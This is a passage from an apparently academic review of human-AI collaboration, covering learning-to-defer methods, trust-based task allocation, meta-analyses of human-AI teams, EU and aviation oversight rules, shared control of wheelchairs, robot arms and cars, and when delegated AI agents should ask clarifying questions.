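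Training also needs a smooth substitute for the loss, called a surrogate. A tiny adjustment to a program usually leaves its count of right and wrong answers unchanged, so researchers can't use the count to work out which way to adjust the program. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with enough data and a flexible enough model, also minimises the real loss. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) credits Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with a consistent surrogate for one expert, which Verma and colleagues, among others, extended to several.

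Many hospitals can't retrain a program they have bought. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) sets out a two-stage method for such cases, in which researchers train the predictor first and the deferral rule second. The rule may also choose among several experts, each with a different penalty for deferring to them. If a junior doctor is right 85% of the time with a penalty of 0.02, and a specialist is right 95% of the time with a penalty of 0.10, subtracting the penalty from accuracy gives the specialist a slightly higher score, 0.85 to 0.83.

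All of these methods assume that the expert will perform as she did in the training data. If the radiologist's accuracy on difficult films falls to 65% at the end of a night shift, the AI should read those films itself, since it gets 70% right. A rule learned from her daytime readings will still pass them to her. Researchers have begun to study experts whose performance changes over time and experts who were not in the training data, but a hospital that uses a simpler method has to recheck its staff's accuracy periodically.

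### A test with real radiologists

Most tests of deferral simulate the human expert. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real readings of 324 chest X-rays by up to ten radiologists, who judged each X-ray with or without AI assistance. The system had to decide on 14 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart. On average, the AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with assistance 92.3%.

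Ordinary deferral, which chose between the AI and an unassisted radiologist, got 92.0% of cases right, which was no improvement. Sun and colleagues then added the option of giving a radiologist the film along with the AI's guidance. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system deferred only 38.2% of cases.

To reduce errors from 8% of cases with the AI alone to 2.5%, the whole system must have been very good at finding the AI's mistakes. Even if every remaining error was in a case the AI kept, at least 5.5 of those 8 percentage points, or about 69% of the AI's errors, must have been in the 38.2% of cases it passed on.

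The result is promising but rather odd. Assisted radiologists were only 0.4 points better than unassisted ones on average, yet adding them as an option improved the result by 5.5 points. A lookup table with 14 entries, which used only the name of the finding and not the image or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary deferral failed because its model overfitted a fairly small dataset. If so, a larger dataset may narrow the gap between the two methods.

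The researchers also had to combine the radiologists' answers into a single "meta-expert", because different radiologists had read different films. A hospital would have one particular radiologist on duty, whose strengths may be quite different. On two larger datasets, ordinary deferral did beat every individual reader, with 95.0% and 95.3%, and the version with guidance reached 98.8% and 96.9%. But those datasets contained no assisted readings, so the researchers simulated both the assisted readings and the AI's predictions.

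A simple loss function also did better than the formal surrogate designed for deferral. The surrogate's theoretical guarantees apply only with enough data, and 324 films were evidently too few.

### Allocating tasks by trust

Deferral needs many past examples of the same kind of decision. A factory robot may have to assign a task that neither it nor its co-worker has done before. Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021), in *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation*, propose using the capability model described earlier, which predicts success from what a task requires and what an agent has managed so far. For each agent, the robot computes

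expected reward = trust × reward for success + (1 − trust) × penalty for failure − cost of using the agent,

and the agent with the higher figure gets the task.

For example, suppose success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 20, and assigning the task to the worker subtracts 2 points and to the robot 1. If the robot's trust is 0.90 in the worker and 0.80 in itself, the worker scores 9 − 2 − 2 = 5 and the robot 8 − 4 − 1 = 3, so she gets the task. For an easier task, with trust of 0.98 and 0.97, she scores 7.4 and the robot 8.1, so the robot keeps it. With these numbers, the robot gives her the task whenever its trust in her exceeds its trust in itself by more than 1/30. This is the same as the deferral rule, with the penalty for asking expressed in points.

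The capability model can represent trust in both directions, but the allocation uses only the robot's trust in the worker and in itself. If the worker gives the robot only a 0.5 chance of succeeding at the easier task, the robot's score by her estimate is −6, and she will probably want to do the task herself. Ali and colleagues recognise that one partner may then interrupt the other, and leave the human's trust and negotiation between the two to future work. They report no test of the allocation itself.

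Other researchers have allocated tasks using the human's trust alone. *Human-Robot Trust Integrated Task Allocation and Symbolic Motion Planning* (Liao, Wang and Zheng, 2018) describes a planner that divides work among several robots to maximise their supervisor's total trust, and asks her before it reallocates a task. The simulation had five robots and three sets of tasks. The plan with the most trust isn't necessarily the one most likely to succeed. When the supervisor accepts a reallocation, the model adjusts her trust in the chosen robot in one direction and her trust in the robots passed over in the other. If the chosen robot gains trust, it becomes more likely to be chosen again, whether or not it was the best one for the job.

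The Expectation Comparison Trust model, from Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, also covers only human trust in robots. Trust changes when a robot does better or worse than people expected:

new trust = (1 − γ) × old trust + α × tanh(β × (performance − expectation)).

The function tanh limits how much any one surprise can change trust, and γ makes trust fade. Suppose trust is 0.60, α is 0.1, β is 2 and γ is 0.01. If a robot performs at 0.9 when people expected 0.7, trust in it rises to about 0.63. If it performs exactly as expected, trust falls to 0.594 and keeps falling for as long as the robot meets expectations. Obi and colleagues intend the fading for periods without interaction, but the formula applies it after every task, so the most predictable robots would gradually lose complex tasks.

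The new model was compared with three others and with no trust model in a simulated search-and-rescue mission with ten sites to visit. In teams of two humans and two robots, the new model and the version with no trust model both completed 35% of tasks. In teams of ten humans and ten robots, the new model and Guo and Yang's Beta model tied for the best success rate, at 82%. The new model was also the fastest, averaging 48.99 seconds per task against 49.14 for the next best.

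That lead of 0.15 seconds is far too small to matter, since completion times varied by nine or ten seconds between runs and, with 100 runs per model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 seconds. The rise from 35% to 82% doesn't show that the trust model works especially well with large teams either, because five times as many agents were visiting the same ten sites. The experiments also used simulated humans. For now, trust-based allocation is a reasonable way to use estimates that a robot already has, but there is little evidence that it improves a team's results.

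### When combinations beat the better partner

Many organisations show the AI's advice to a person and let her make the final decision, without using deferral or trust scores. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The experiments supplied 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations.

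Human-AI combinations did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.23), so on average, using only the better partner would have given better results. How the combinations compared with the better partner depended heavily on the circumstances.

| Cases compared with the better partner | Mean effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
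|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better than AI when alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than human when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Subtasks assigned in advance | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

Humans and AI together clearly did better than either alone only when the human was better at the task than the AI. The gain on content-creation tasks might be due to chance, although the difference between those tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, though many researchers have worked on both.

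One set of experiments kept the AI's accuracy at 73% and changed the task. The results suggest why it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI by itself. They could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe an AI.

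These results provide limited evidence about deferral, because in over 95% of the systems a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the subtasks in advance. Their combined result, in the last row of the table, has an interval wide enough to include a moderate loss or a large gain. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against giving people advice on everything and assuming it will help, but case-by-case allocation remains largely untested.

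The average also hides a lot of variation. I² was 97.7%, which means nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments, not sampling error. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the experiments predate frontier language models and mostly involved classifiers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

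A newer review gives less reason to hope that better AI would fix the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date by finding studies, checking whether they qualify and extracting the results. The included studies concern generative AI and hardly overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone. An automated review could make systematic mistakes in reading papers, so people should check a sample of its work. Still, the agreement between two such different sets of studies is hard to dismiss. The finding is also roughly what we would expect from the earlier results, because AI systems become the stronger partner in more tasks as they improve.

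In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analyse all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and draw a more optimistic conclusion. They argue that the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. The objection is serious because a participant who never finds out whether the AI was right cannot learn when to rely on it, whereas a radiologist who hears how her patients fared can. They want new experiments that build in learning and test its effects. Until researchers run them, the objection explains why the average may be too pessimistic for experienced teams, but it does not show that those teams outperform the better partner.

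Assigning the right tasks matters for generative AI too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when the tasks were ones the AI could do well. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without it. A deferral rule would have left that task to the consultants, if the rule could have recognised in advance that the task was beyond the AI.

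### What the rules require

Accuracy is only one reason to give a person the final say. Gao and colleagues would reserve the final decision for people no matter how advanced the AI becomes, but lawmakers have been more flexible.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting.

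Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system that settles some cases by itself and refers the rest to a person could comply. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

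None of these duties applies yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades systems by how much authority the human keeps. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance, not law, defines three levels, each with two parts.

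| EASA level | Role of the AI system | Human authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | helps the person gather and analyse information | full |
| 1B | helps the person decide | full |
| 2A, cooperation | carries out set tasks towards the person's goal | full |
| 2B, collaboration | works with the person on a shared goal | partial |
| 3A | decides and acts, with the person stepping in when alerted | limited |
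| 3B | decides and acts without supervision | none |

EASA calls level 2 "human-AI teaming" and distinguishes cooperation from collaboration. In cooperation, the partners follow a division of tasks fixed in advance and don't need a shared picture of the situation. Collaboration requires that shared picture and lets the partners change the division as they work. Partial authority at level 2B therefore requires communication. The scheme still gives each system a single grade, but it states the person's authority explicitly, whereas readers have to infer it from the ten-level scale.

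Giving people the final say can reduce accuracy. In the hotel-review experiment, letting people overrule the AI lowered accuracy by 4 points. A lawmaker can accept such a loss because someone should answer for the decision, or because a person may catch a rare disaster that barely affects average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where the law rules out full automation, human-AI combinations should be compared with people alone, whom they usually outperformed.

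### Authority without time or knowledge

These arguments for human authority assume that the person can use it. Suppose the program drafts reports on 500 films a day and the radiologist may change any of them. In an eight-hour day, she has under 58 seconds for each report. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can check only 160. If the program makes 25 mistakes a day and she picks films at random, she will examine about 8 of them. If she recognises three quarters of those, she will correct 6, and the other 19 mistakes will go out under her name.

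Deferral can make much better use of her three minutes. If the 160 films with the program's lowest confidence scores contain 20 of its mistakes, she will correct 15. But she will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence, and neither she nor the hospital will learn how many there are. Using a few of her checks on random films would slightly reduce accuracy today but show whether the rule is missing mistakes.

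The radiologist needs the ability to judge the film independently as well as the time to do it. In the Mars landing experiment described earlier, the uninformed participants had final authority over every decision but mostly agreed with the AI. A hospital can test for this by adding films with known answers and measuring how many of the program's mistakes the radiologist reverses before they do harm, and how many of its correct readings she leaves alone. If she approves wrong readings at the same rate as correct ones, her approval does not protect patients, although she may still take the blame. Supervising an agent that asks for approval at every step can fail in the same way.

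People can have authority over an automated system even when they can't intervene in a particular case. A driver has no time to overrule an emergency brake, but she or a regulator can look at its record and decide whether cars should have one. A head of radiology can likewise switch off a program whose error rate has risen, without reading any films. This kind of authority requires reliable statistics and the power to stop the system. It works over weeks instead of seconds, so it can't help a patient whose film the program has just misread.

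Someone must also be responsible for setting the deferral rule. In the earlier example, the radiologist's advantage on difficult films was 0.20. If an administrator who wants to save money raises the cost of asking from 0.05 to 0.25, the program will stop sending films to her. Her job description and her right to overrule the program will be the same, but the administrator will have moved the decisions on difficult films from her to the program.

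## Sharing control of one action

With deferral, either the program or the radiologist handles each X-ray. The work can't be divided that way in a powered wheelchair with steering assistance, because the rider's joystick and the software both affect the same movement many times a second. The designer therefore needs a rule for combining their commands.

### Averaging two commands

The usual rule is linear blending, a weighted average:

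command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × machine's command.

The weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many older kinds of assistance fit this formula. A robot that takes over when its hand gets close to an object switches α from 0 to 1. A virtual fixture, which guides the operator's hand like a ruler, blends her movement with the nearest movement along a set path.

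Averaging can fail even when both commands are safe. Suppose a pillar stands in front of the wheelchair, and the chair's centre must pass at least 0.5 m to one side of the pillar's centre. The rider steers to pass 1 m to the left, and the software 1 m to the right. If left is negative, the blended course passes the pillar's centre at −1 + 2α metres. With equal weights this is zero, so the chair hits the pillar head-on. Any α between 0.25 and 0.75 leads to a collision.

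*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) proves that linear blending is in general not the best way to combine safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. Blending works only if the person and the machine each have a single plausible course. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a joint model that considers several possible courses for each and picks the most probable combination. Suppose the software estimates a probability of 0.6 that the rider will go left and 0.4 that she will go right, and rates its own left and right routes at 0.45 and 0.55. Blending would average her most likely route, left, with the software's, right, and the chair would hit the pillar. The joint model gives almost no weight to combinations in which the two disagree, so it compares 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 for left with 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22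 for right, and the chair goes left.

A simpler remedy is a guard that ignores any unsafe command from the person. Trautman objects that the person may know something the machine doesn't. In a thought experiment, he describes a crowd waiting for a lift and a robot's operator who hears that the lift is about to arrive. She steers straight ahead because the crowd will soon clear, but the guard ignores her and sends the robot along the wall. Trautman's own method is optimal only if its joint model is right, and he acknowledges that nobody has the full model in advance.

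Another option is to blend first and then correct the result. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm. A control barrier function limits how quickly the arm may use up its remaining clearance. In a simplified version, each step may use at most half of the clearance beyond a safety margin. If the arm starts with 20 cm beyond the margin, it may move 10 cm closer, then 5 cm, then 2.5 cm, so it never crosses the margin.

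In simulations and in a virtual-reality study with ten people, this filter reduced the time the arm spent too close to obstacles without worsening task performance. The guarantee is approximate, because the software works in discrete steps and satisfies the limit only to within a numerical tolerance. A filter like this also doesn't choose which side of the pillar to pass, so if the blended command points straight at the pillar, the nearest safe command may be to stop.

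### Setting the weight from confidence

Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on how confident the robot is about the person's goal. It can infer the goal by inverse planning, as described earlier, or simply assume that she wants the nearest object. One measure of confidence uses the distance d between her hand and the predicted object:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d / D),

where D is the distance beyond which the robot has no confidence at all. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. A timid robot raises α gradually and never takes full control. An aggressive one takes over once confidence passes a threshold. The measure is crude, since confidence also rises when her hand merely passes close to an object on its way to another.

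Dragan and Srinivasa tested both styles with eight students, who moved their own arms to guide a robot arm towards the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the researchers told the robot which object the student wanted. In the other half, the robot assumed the student wanted the nearer object until the student's movements brought the hand closer to the right one. Tasks took about 30 seconds longer when the robot started with the wrong goal. They also took about 19 seconds longer with the aggressive robot than with the timid one. But on hard tasks where the robot had the right goal, every student finished faster with the aggressive robot.

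The timid robot's overall lead therefore depends on the aggressive robot being wrong half the time. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive assistance would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. This estimate is rough because it comes from only eight students.

Aggressive help also made the students' goals harder to predict, because they moved less precisely when the robot did most of the moving. When the robot headed for the wrong object, they quickly pulled against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. A robot could watch for this resistance and give way sooner. A later version of the paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on the particular user.

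### Helping before the goal is certain

A robot that waits until it is confident may give little help, since a person's goal is often unclear until she has almost reached it. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, therefore treat the task as a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the person's goal. The robot keeps a probability for every goal and looks for a movement that is useful on average:

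expected cost of a movement = Σ P(goal) × cost of reaching that goal after the movement.

Suppose a cup and a block each stand 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, so both are 50 cm away. The robot can move its hand 10 cm and tries to minimise the expected remaining distance to the object the person wants. If it moves straight ahead, the hand will be 42.4 cm from both objects. If it heads for the cup, the hand will be 40 cm from the cup and 48.2 cm from the block, an average of 44.1 cm when the odds are even. Moving straight ahead is therefore better when the robot has no idea which object the person wants. Of these two movements, heading for the cup becomes better once the probability that the person wants it exceeds about 0.7.

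This works only when one movement can bring the hand closer to all the goals. If the hand is already between the cup and the block, moving towards one means moving away from the other, and the robot has to wait for more evidence.

Solving the POMDP exactly would take too much computation for continuous movement. The formula above is a shortcut called hindsight optimization, which assumes that the robot will learn the goal immediately after its next movement. A robot that plans this way never moves just to find out what the person wants. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) considers this acceptable because the person already gives the robot information by steering. The shortcut also keeps the robot from pushing against her just to test her reaction.

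The robot updates its probabilities only from her joystick commands, not from the arm's movement. Otherwise it might move the arm towards the cup, count that movement as evidence that she wanted the cup, and become more confident without any new evidence from her.

### What users gained and disliked

Javdani and colleagues compared this method with confidence-based blending in two studies. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less. But they felt more in control with blending, and their average preference was 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant blending, 7 meant the new method and 4 meant no preference. With so few people, the preference could be due to chance, but it shows that saving time doesn't guarantee that people will like a system.

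The second study's analysis covered 22 people who used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food with a fork. Their joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so they had to switch modes to use the others. Each person tried four methods: unassisted control, blending, the new method and full autonomy. People speared the right bite more often and faster with the new method than with blending or unassisted control. Eight of the 22 never had to switch modes with the new method.

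Blending reduced joystick movement but, surprisingly, wasn't reliably better than unassisted control in success rate, speed or number of mode switches. For 69% of the time, the robot's estimate of the goal was too uncertain for it to help. The hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start and was the same for every bite, so the new method could help with it immediately. Blending began to help only after people had done most of the turning themselves.

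This time people ranked the new method above blending. Full autonomy was the fastest, but the system chose the bite, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, people ranked full autonomy below unassisted control, though the difference was not reliable.

The feeding task suited the new method unusually well, because much of the difficulty was common to all the goals. The participants were able-bodied, so the study doesn't show how people who need such an arm every day would judge it. When the camera's estimate of the food's position was wrong, the new method kept moving the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect this struggle and reduce its help.

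### Learned assistance

Blending and hindsight optimization both need a list of goals and a way to reach each one. Some newer systems learn from recorded movements instead. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) presents a probabilistic framework for shared control in navigation. It describes the main planning challenge as coordinating with users who might do several different things, which is the difficulty that led to the collision with the pillar.

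Diffusion models offer one way to deal with this problem. During training, the software adds random noise to skilled operators' recorded commands and learns to remove it. To assist a new user, it adds some noise to her command and then removes it. This produces a similar command that a skilled operator might have given. If skilled riders always passed the pillar on the left or the right, a command that points slightly left of it should become one that passes clearly to the left.

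The amount of noise works much like α. A little noise leaves her command almost unchanged, while a lot erases it, so the software determines the action. The method doesn't need a list of goals, but it tends to pull her commands towards what the skilled operators usually did. If a rider wants to stop beside the pillar to talk to a friend, the software may keep steering the chair past it. A command that resembles a skilled operator's may also be unsafe, so a filter like Guler and colleagues' would still be useful.

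### When the robot has a better plan

Javdani and colleagues assume that the person has chosen the correct goal and won't change it. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions. Suppose a person guides a robot arm towards the left of two bottles, which is too heavy for the arm. The robot could steer towards the right bottle to try to get her to follow, or it could continue towards the left one as she wants.

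The best choice depends on her adaptability, the probability that she switches to the robot's goal when she sees that it differs from hers. The robot can't observe this probability, so it keeps a belief over five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all five are equally likely at first, her average adaptability is 0.5. The robot then moves right and she keeps pushing left. If both goals are clear from these movements, the robot uses Bayes' rule to multiply each value's probability by one minus that value, and the average drops to 0.25. If she resists again, it drops to 0.17. If she had followed the robot the first time, the average would have risen to 0.75.

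The rewards determine how long the robot persists. It earns 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other, and loses 0.32 for each step of apparent disagreement. It loses 0.96 points over three such steps, slightly less than the extra point for the better bottle, but 1.28 over four. Ignoring any discount for delay, the robot should therefore give way if it expects more than three further steps of disagreement. Without the penalty for disagreement, it would always ignore her, because her joystick doesn't move the arm directly.

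Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model with 51 people. Each person said which of two bottles the robot should take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal. Each participant cleared the table three times with one of three robots. The first robot always went for the better bottle, the second followed the person's preference, and the third used the mutual adaptation model.

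With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people took the better bottle on the last attempt, and 12 did so at least once. With the robot that followed their preference, only 2 of 17 ever changed bottles. People rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average, higher than for the robot that always insisted. Trust did not differ significantly between the adaptive robot and the one that followed their preference, but with 16 or 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

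The instructions may explain part of the difference in trust. The researchers warned the groups with the adaptive robot and the robot that followed preferences that their robot might not follow their inputs, but they did not warn the group with the insistent robot. That group had less reason to expect resistance and may have taken it for a fault.

The robot was also right about the better bottle in every trial, because the researchers had defined it that way. If a real robot misjudged which bottle was heavier, it would lead the most adaptable people to the wrong one, while stubborn people would get the right one. A person's adaptability is therefore a poor guide to whose choice should prevail, unless the robot also considers how likely it is to be wrong.

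### Forces on the steering wheel

In haptic shared control, the person and the machine act on the same physical control and communicate by touch. For example, a motor turns a car's steering wheel towards the angle the software has chosen. The driver feels the pull and can follow or resist it.

A simple model treats the driver's arms and the motor as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards its own target angle. The wheel settles at

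angle = (k_d × driver's target + k_c × car's target) / (k_d + k_c),

where k_d and k_c are the stiffness of the driver's arms and of the motor. This is linear blending with α = k_c / (k_d + k_c), but the driver can change the weight herself by stiffening her arms.

Suppose that, to avoid a box on the road, the driver aims for 10 degrees left and the car for 10 degrees right. If both have a stiffness of 0.2 newton metres per degree, the wheel stays straight and she feels a pull of 2 newton metres to the right. If she quadruples her stiffness to 0.8, the wheel turns 6 degrees left and the pull rises to 3.2 newton metres. The car can still hit the box if the two targets average out, but she can tell at once from the pull that the car is aiming for the other side, while she has time to overpower it. A wheelchair rider with an ordinary joystick would have no such warning until the chair failed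 to turn. Guler and colleagues cite human-factors research in which people were more satisfied with assistance they could feel or see than with hidden blending.

The contact also lets a sensor measure how hard the driver resists, and the software can reduce the motor's stiffness if she keeps resisting. This evidence is ambiguous, because she may be resting her hands heavily on the wheel. The designer also has to choose how strong the motor should be. A weak pull is easy to miss, a strong one tires the driver's arms, and one she can't overpower prevents her from overriding the car.

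### Handing over the whole task

Haptic guidance requires the driver to keep her hands on the wheel. A car that drives itself part of the time lets her take them off, but must return control to her when it reaches a situation it can't handle. It does this with a takeover request, usually a sound, light or vibration. The time budget is the time between the request and when the car would reach the hazard if nobody acted.

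Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second detects a stopped lorry 240 metres ahead and immediately issues a takeover request. The time budget is 8 seconds, but the driver can't use all of it to get ready. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, takes 75 metres, so she has to start braking within 165 metres, or 5.5 seconds. If she brakes half as hard, she needs 150 metres and has only 3 seconds before she must start. In that time she has to look up, find the lorry, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and move her hands or feet. The later discussion of how awareness and control affect each other covers her awareness before the request.

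Researchers usually measure the time from the request to her first glance at the road, her first contact with the wheel or pedals, and her first deliberate steering or braking. Wan and colleagues' simulator study, for example, tried to predict drivers' reaction times. Other measures describe how well she drives afterwards, such as how close she comes to the lorry, how hard she brakes and how far she strays from her lane. Both are necessary because a driver can react within a second and still swerve into a car beside her.

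Handover makes it clearer who is steering at each moment, and it lets the driver do something else while the system steers. But she then has limited time to take over, when she is least prepared. With continuous sharing, she is already steering when a hazard appears, but she can't do anything else, and it may be hard to tell whose input caused a mistake.

A sudden handover is also dangerous when the driver is wrong about the hazard. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly believes the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. A car that gives her full control as soon as she grabs the wheel will follow that movement. With the two springs, the car could resist at first. If she pulls towards 30 degrees with a stiffness of 0.4 and the car holds the wheel straight with a stiffness of 1.6, the wheel turns only 6 degrees. The car could then reduce its stiffness over the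 next few seconds until she has full control. But if she has seen a child whom the sensors missed, the same resistance would weaken the swerve that might save the child.

### Feeling in control

People often feel less in control when a machine helps them, even if they perform better. In the feeding study, participants' sense of control declined at each step from unassisted control to blending, then to the new method, and then to full autonomy. In the grasping study, one participant became faster with practice but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

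How much this bothers people seems to depend on the task. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people generally preferred aggressive assistance on hard tasks when the robot had the right goal. On easy tasks they were split, and some chose the timid robot even though it was slightly slower. This fits the results from Javdani and colleagues, whose participants leaned towards blending for simple grasping but preferred more help with the awkward fork.

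Assistance may also feel less intrusive if it acts only when necessary. The ten participants in Guler and colleagues' study reported less interference and more trust with the safety filter, and overall they preferred shared autonomy with the filter. The filter can leave a command almost unchanged until the arm gets close to an obstacle, so people may rarely notice it.

When people are asked only whether they feel in control, the same answer can reflect different complaints. In a 2026 review, Gao and colleagues describe research on automated driving that divides the sense of control into four parts: the freedom to act on one's own wishes, the ability to influence events and teammates effectively, direct efforts to gain control, and ways of compensating when it is lacking. A wheelchair rider may be free to choose her destination but unable to stop the chair from drifting towards a wall, and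 giving her more destinations to choose from wouldn't solve that problem.

People can also feel in control when they aren't. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising that they weren't in control, because the robot was doing what they intended. A researcher can check how much control a person has by calculating how much the robot's movement would change if the person's command changed. At an α of 0.9, moving the commanded position by 10 cm moves the robot's target by only 1 cm.

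Sharing control affects whom people blame. In the feeding study, five of the eight people who had a failed attempt with full autonomy criticised the algorithm. When people shared control, they did not blame the system even for its own mistakes in aligning the fork. A manufacturer could therefore reduce complaints by giving users a token share of control, even when a camera error in locating the food made the fork miss.

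## Questions, approvals and interruptions in long delegated tasks

A wheelchair rider can correct a shared steering system many times a second. A person who delegates an hour's work to an AI agent can't supervise it that closely, and would save little time if they did. Instead, the person and the agent share authority through plans, permissions, questions and stops.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to arrange her trip to a workshop in Cambridge. The agent can browse the web, pay with her card and send emails. At each stage, the researcher and the agent may each know things the other doesn't.

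| Stage | The person may know | The agent may know |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | which Cambridge she means, what she would refuse to pay | which websites and tools it can use |
| Plan | which steps she would object to | what it assumed to fill the gaps |
| Work | that the workshop has moved by a day | that one booking site failed and it switched to another |
| Question | the answer | what depends on the answer |
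| Approval | whether she accepts the price | which cheaper options it rejected |
| Stop | why she stopped it | what it has already booked and can't cancel |
| Result | whether the trip suits her | which steps it skipped |

The user learns most about the agent's intentions when she reads its plan, but that knowledge goes out of date as the work proceeds. The agent learns more about what she wants only when she answers a question or edits, approves or stops something.

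### When to ask

Suppose the agent gives a 70% probability to Cambridge in England and 30% to the one in Massachusetts. The right booking gains 10 points, the wrong one loses 20, and a question loses 2 because it interrupts her. Booking the English hotel at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. Asking yields 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent should ask. At 95% confidence, booking at once yields 8.5 points on average and asking still yields 8, so the agent should book without asking.

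An agent that would otherwise act on its best guess should therefore ask when

probability that the guess is wrong × (gain + loss) > cost of asking.

The left side is the value of information, or how much better the agent expects to do once it has the answer. It is 0.3 × 30 = 9 points in the first case and 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 in the second. The two options break even at about 93% confidence. The rule resembles the one for deferring a single prediction, except that the person supplies a missing fact and the agent continues the work.

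People also give wrong answers, for example because they misread the question. If the researcher's answer is right only 80% of the time and the agent always follows it, asking yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 2 = 2 points, only slightly more than acting at 70% confidence. The agent can do slightly better by combining her answer with its own estimate. If she says Massachusetts, she is right with probability 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. A booking is worth making only if its probability of being right is above two thirds, so the agent should not book in that case, which raises the average to 2.4 points.

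The rule also helps explain why agents present plans. Suppose a trip involves ten independent choices and the agent is 95% confident about each. No single question is worth asking, but the probability that all ten guesses are right is only 0.60. A plan that lists all ten choices has an information value of 15 points, so it is worthwhile even after deducting 5 points for the effort of reading it, provided she reads every line.

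### How well agents ask

Language models don't reliably follow such a rule without training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method therefore uses two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the log-probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the correct answer. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the agent asks something like "Can you tell me more?", the probability may stay at 0.2, in which case the reward is zero. The other reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

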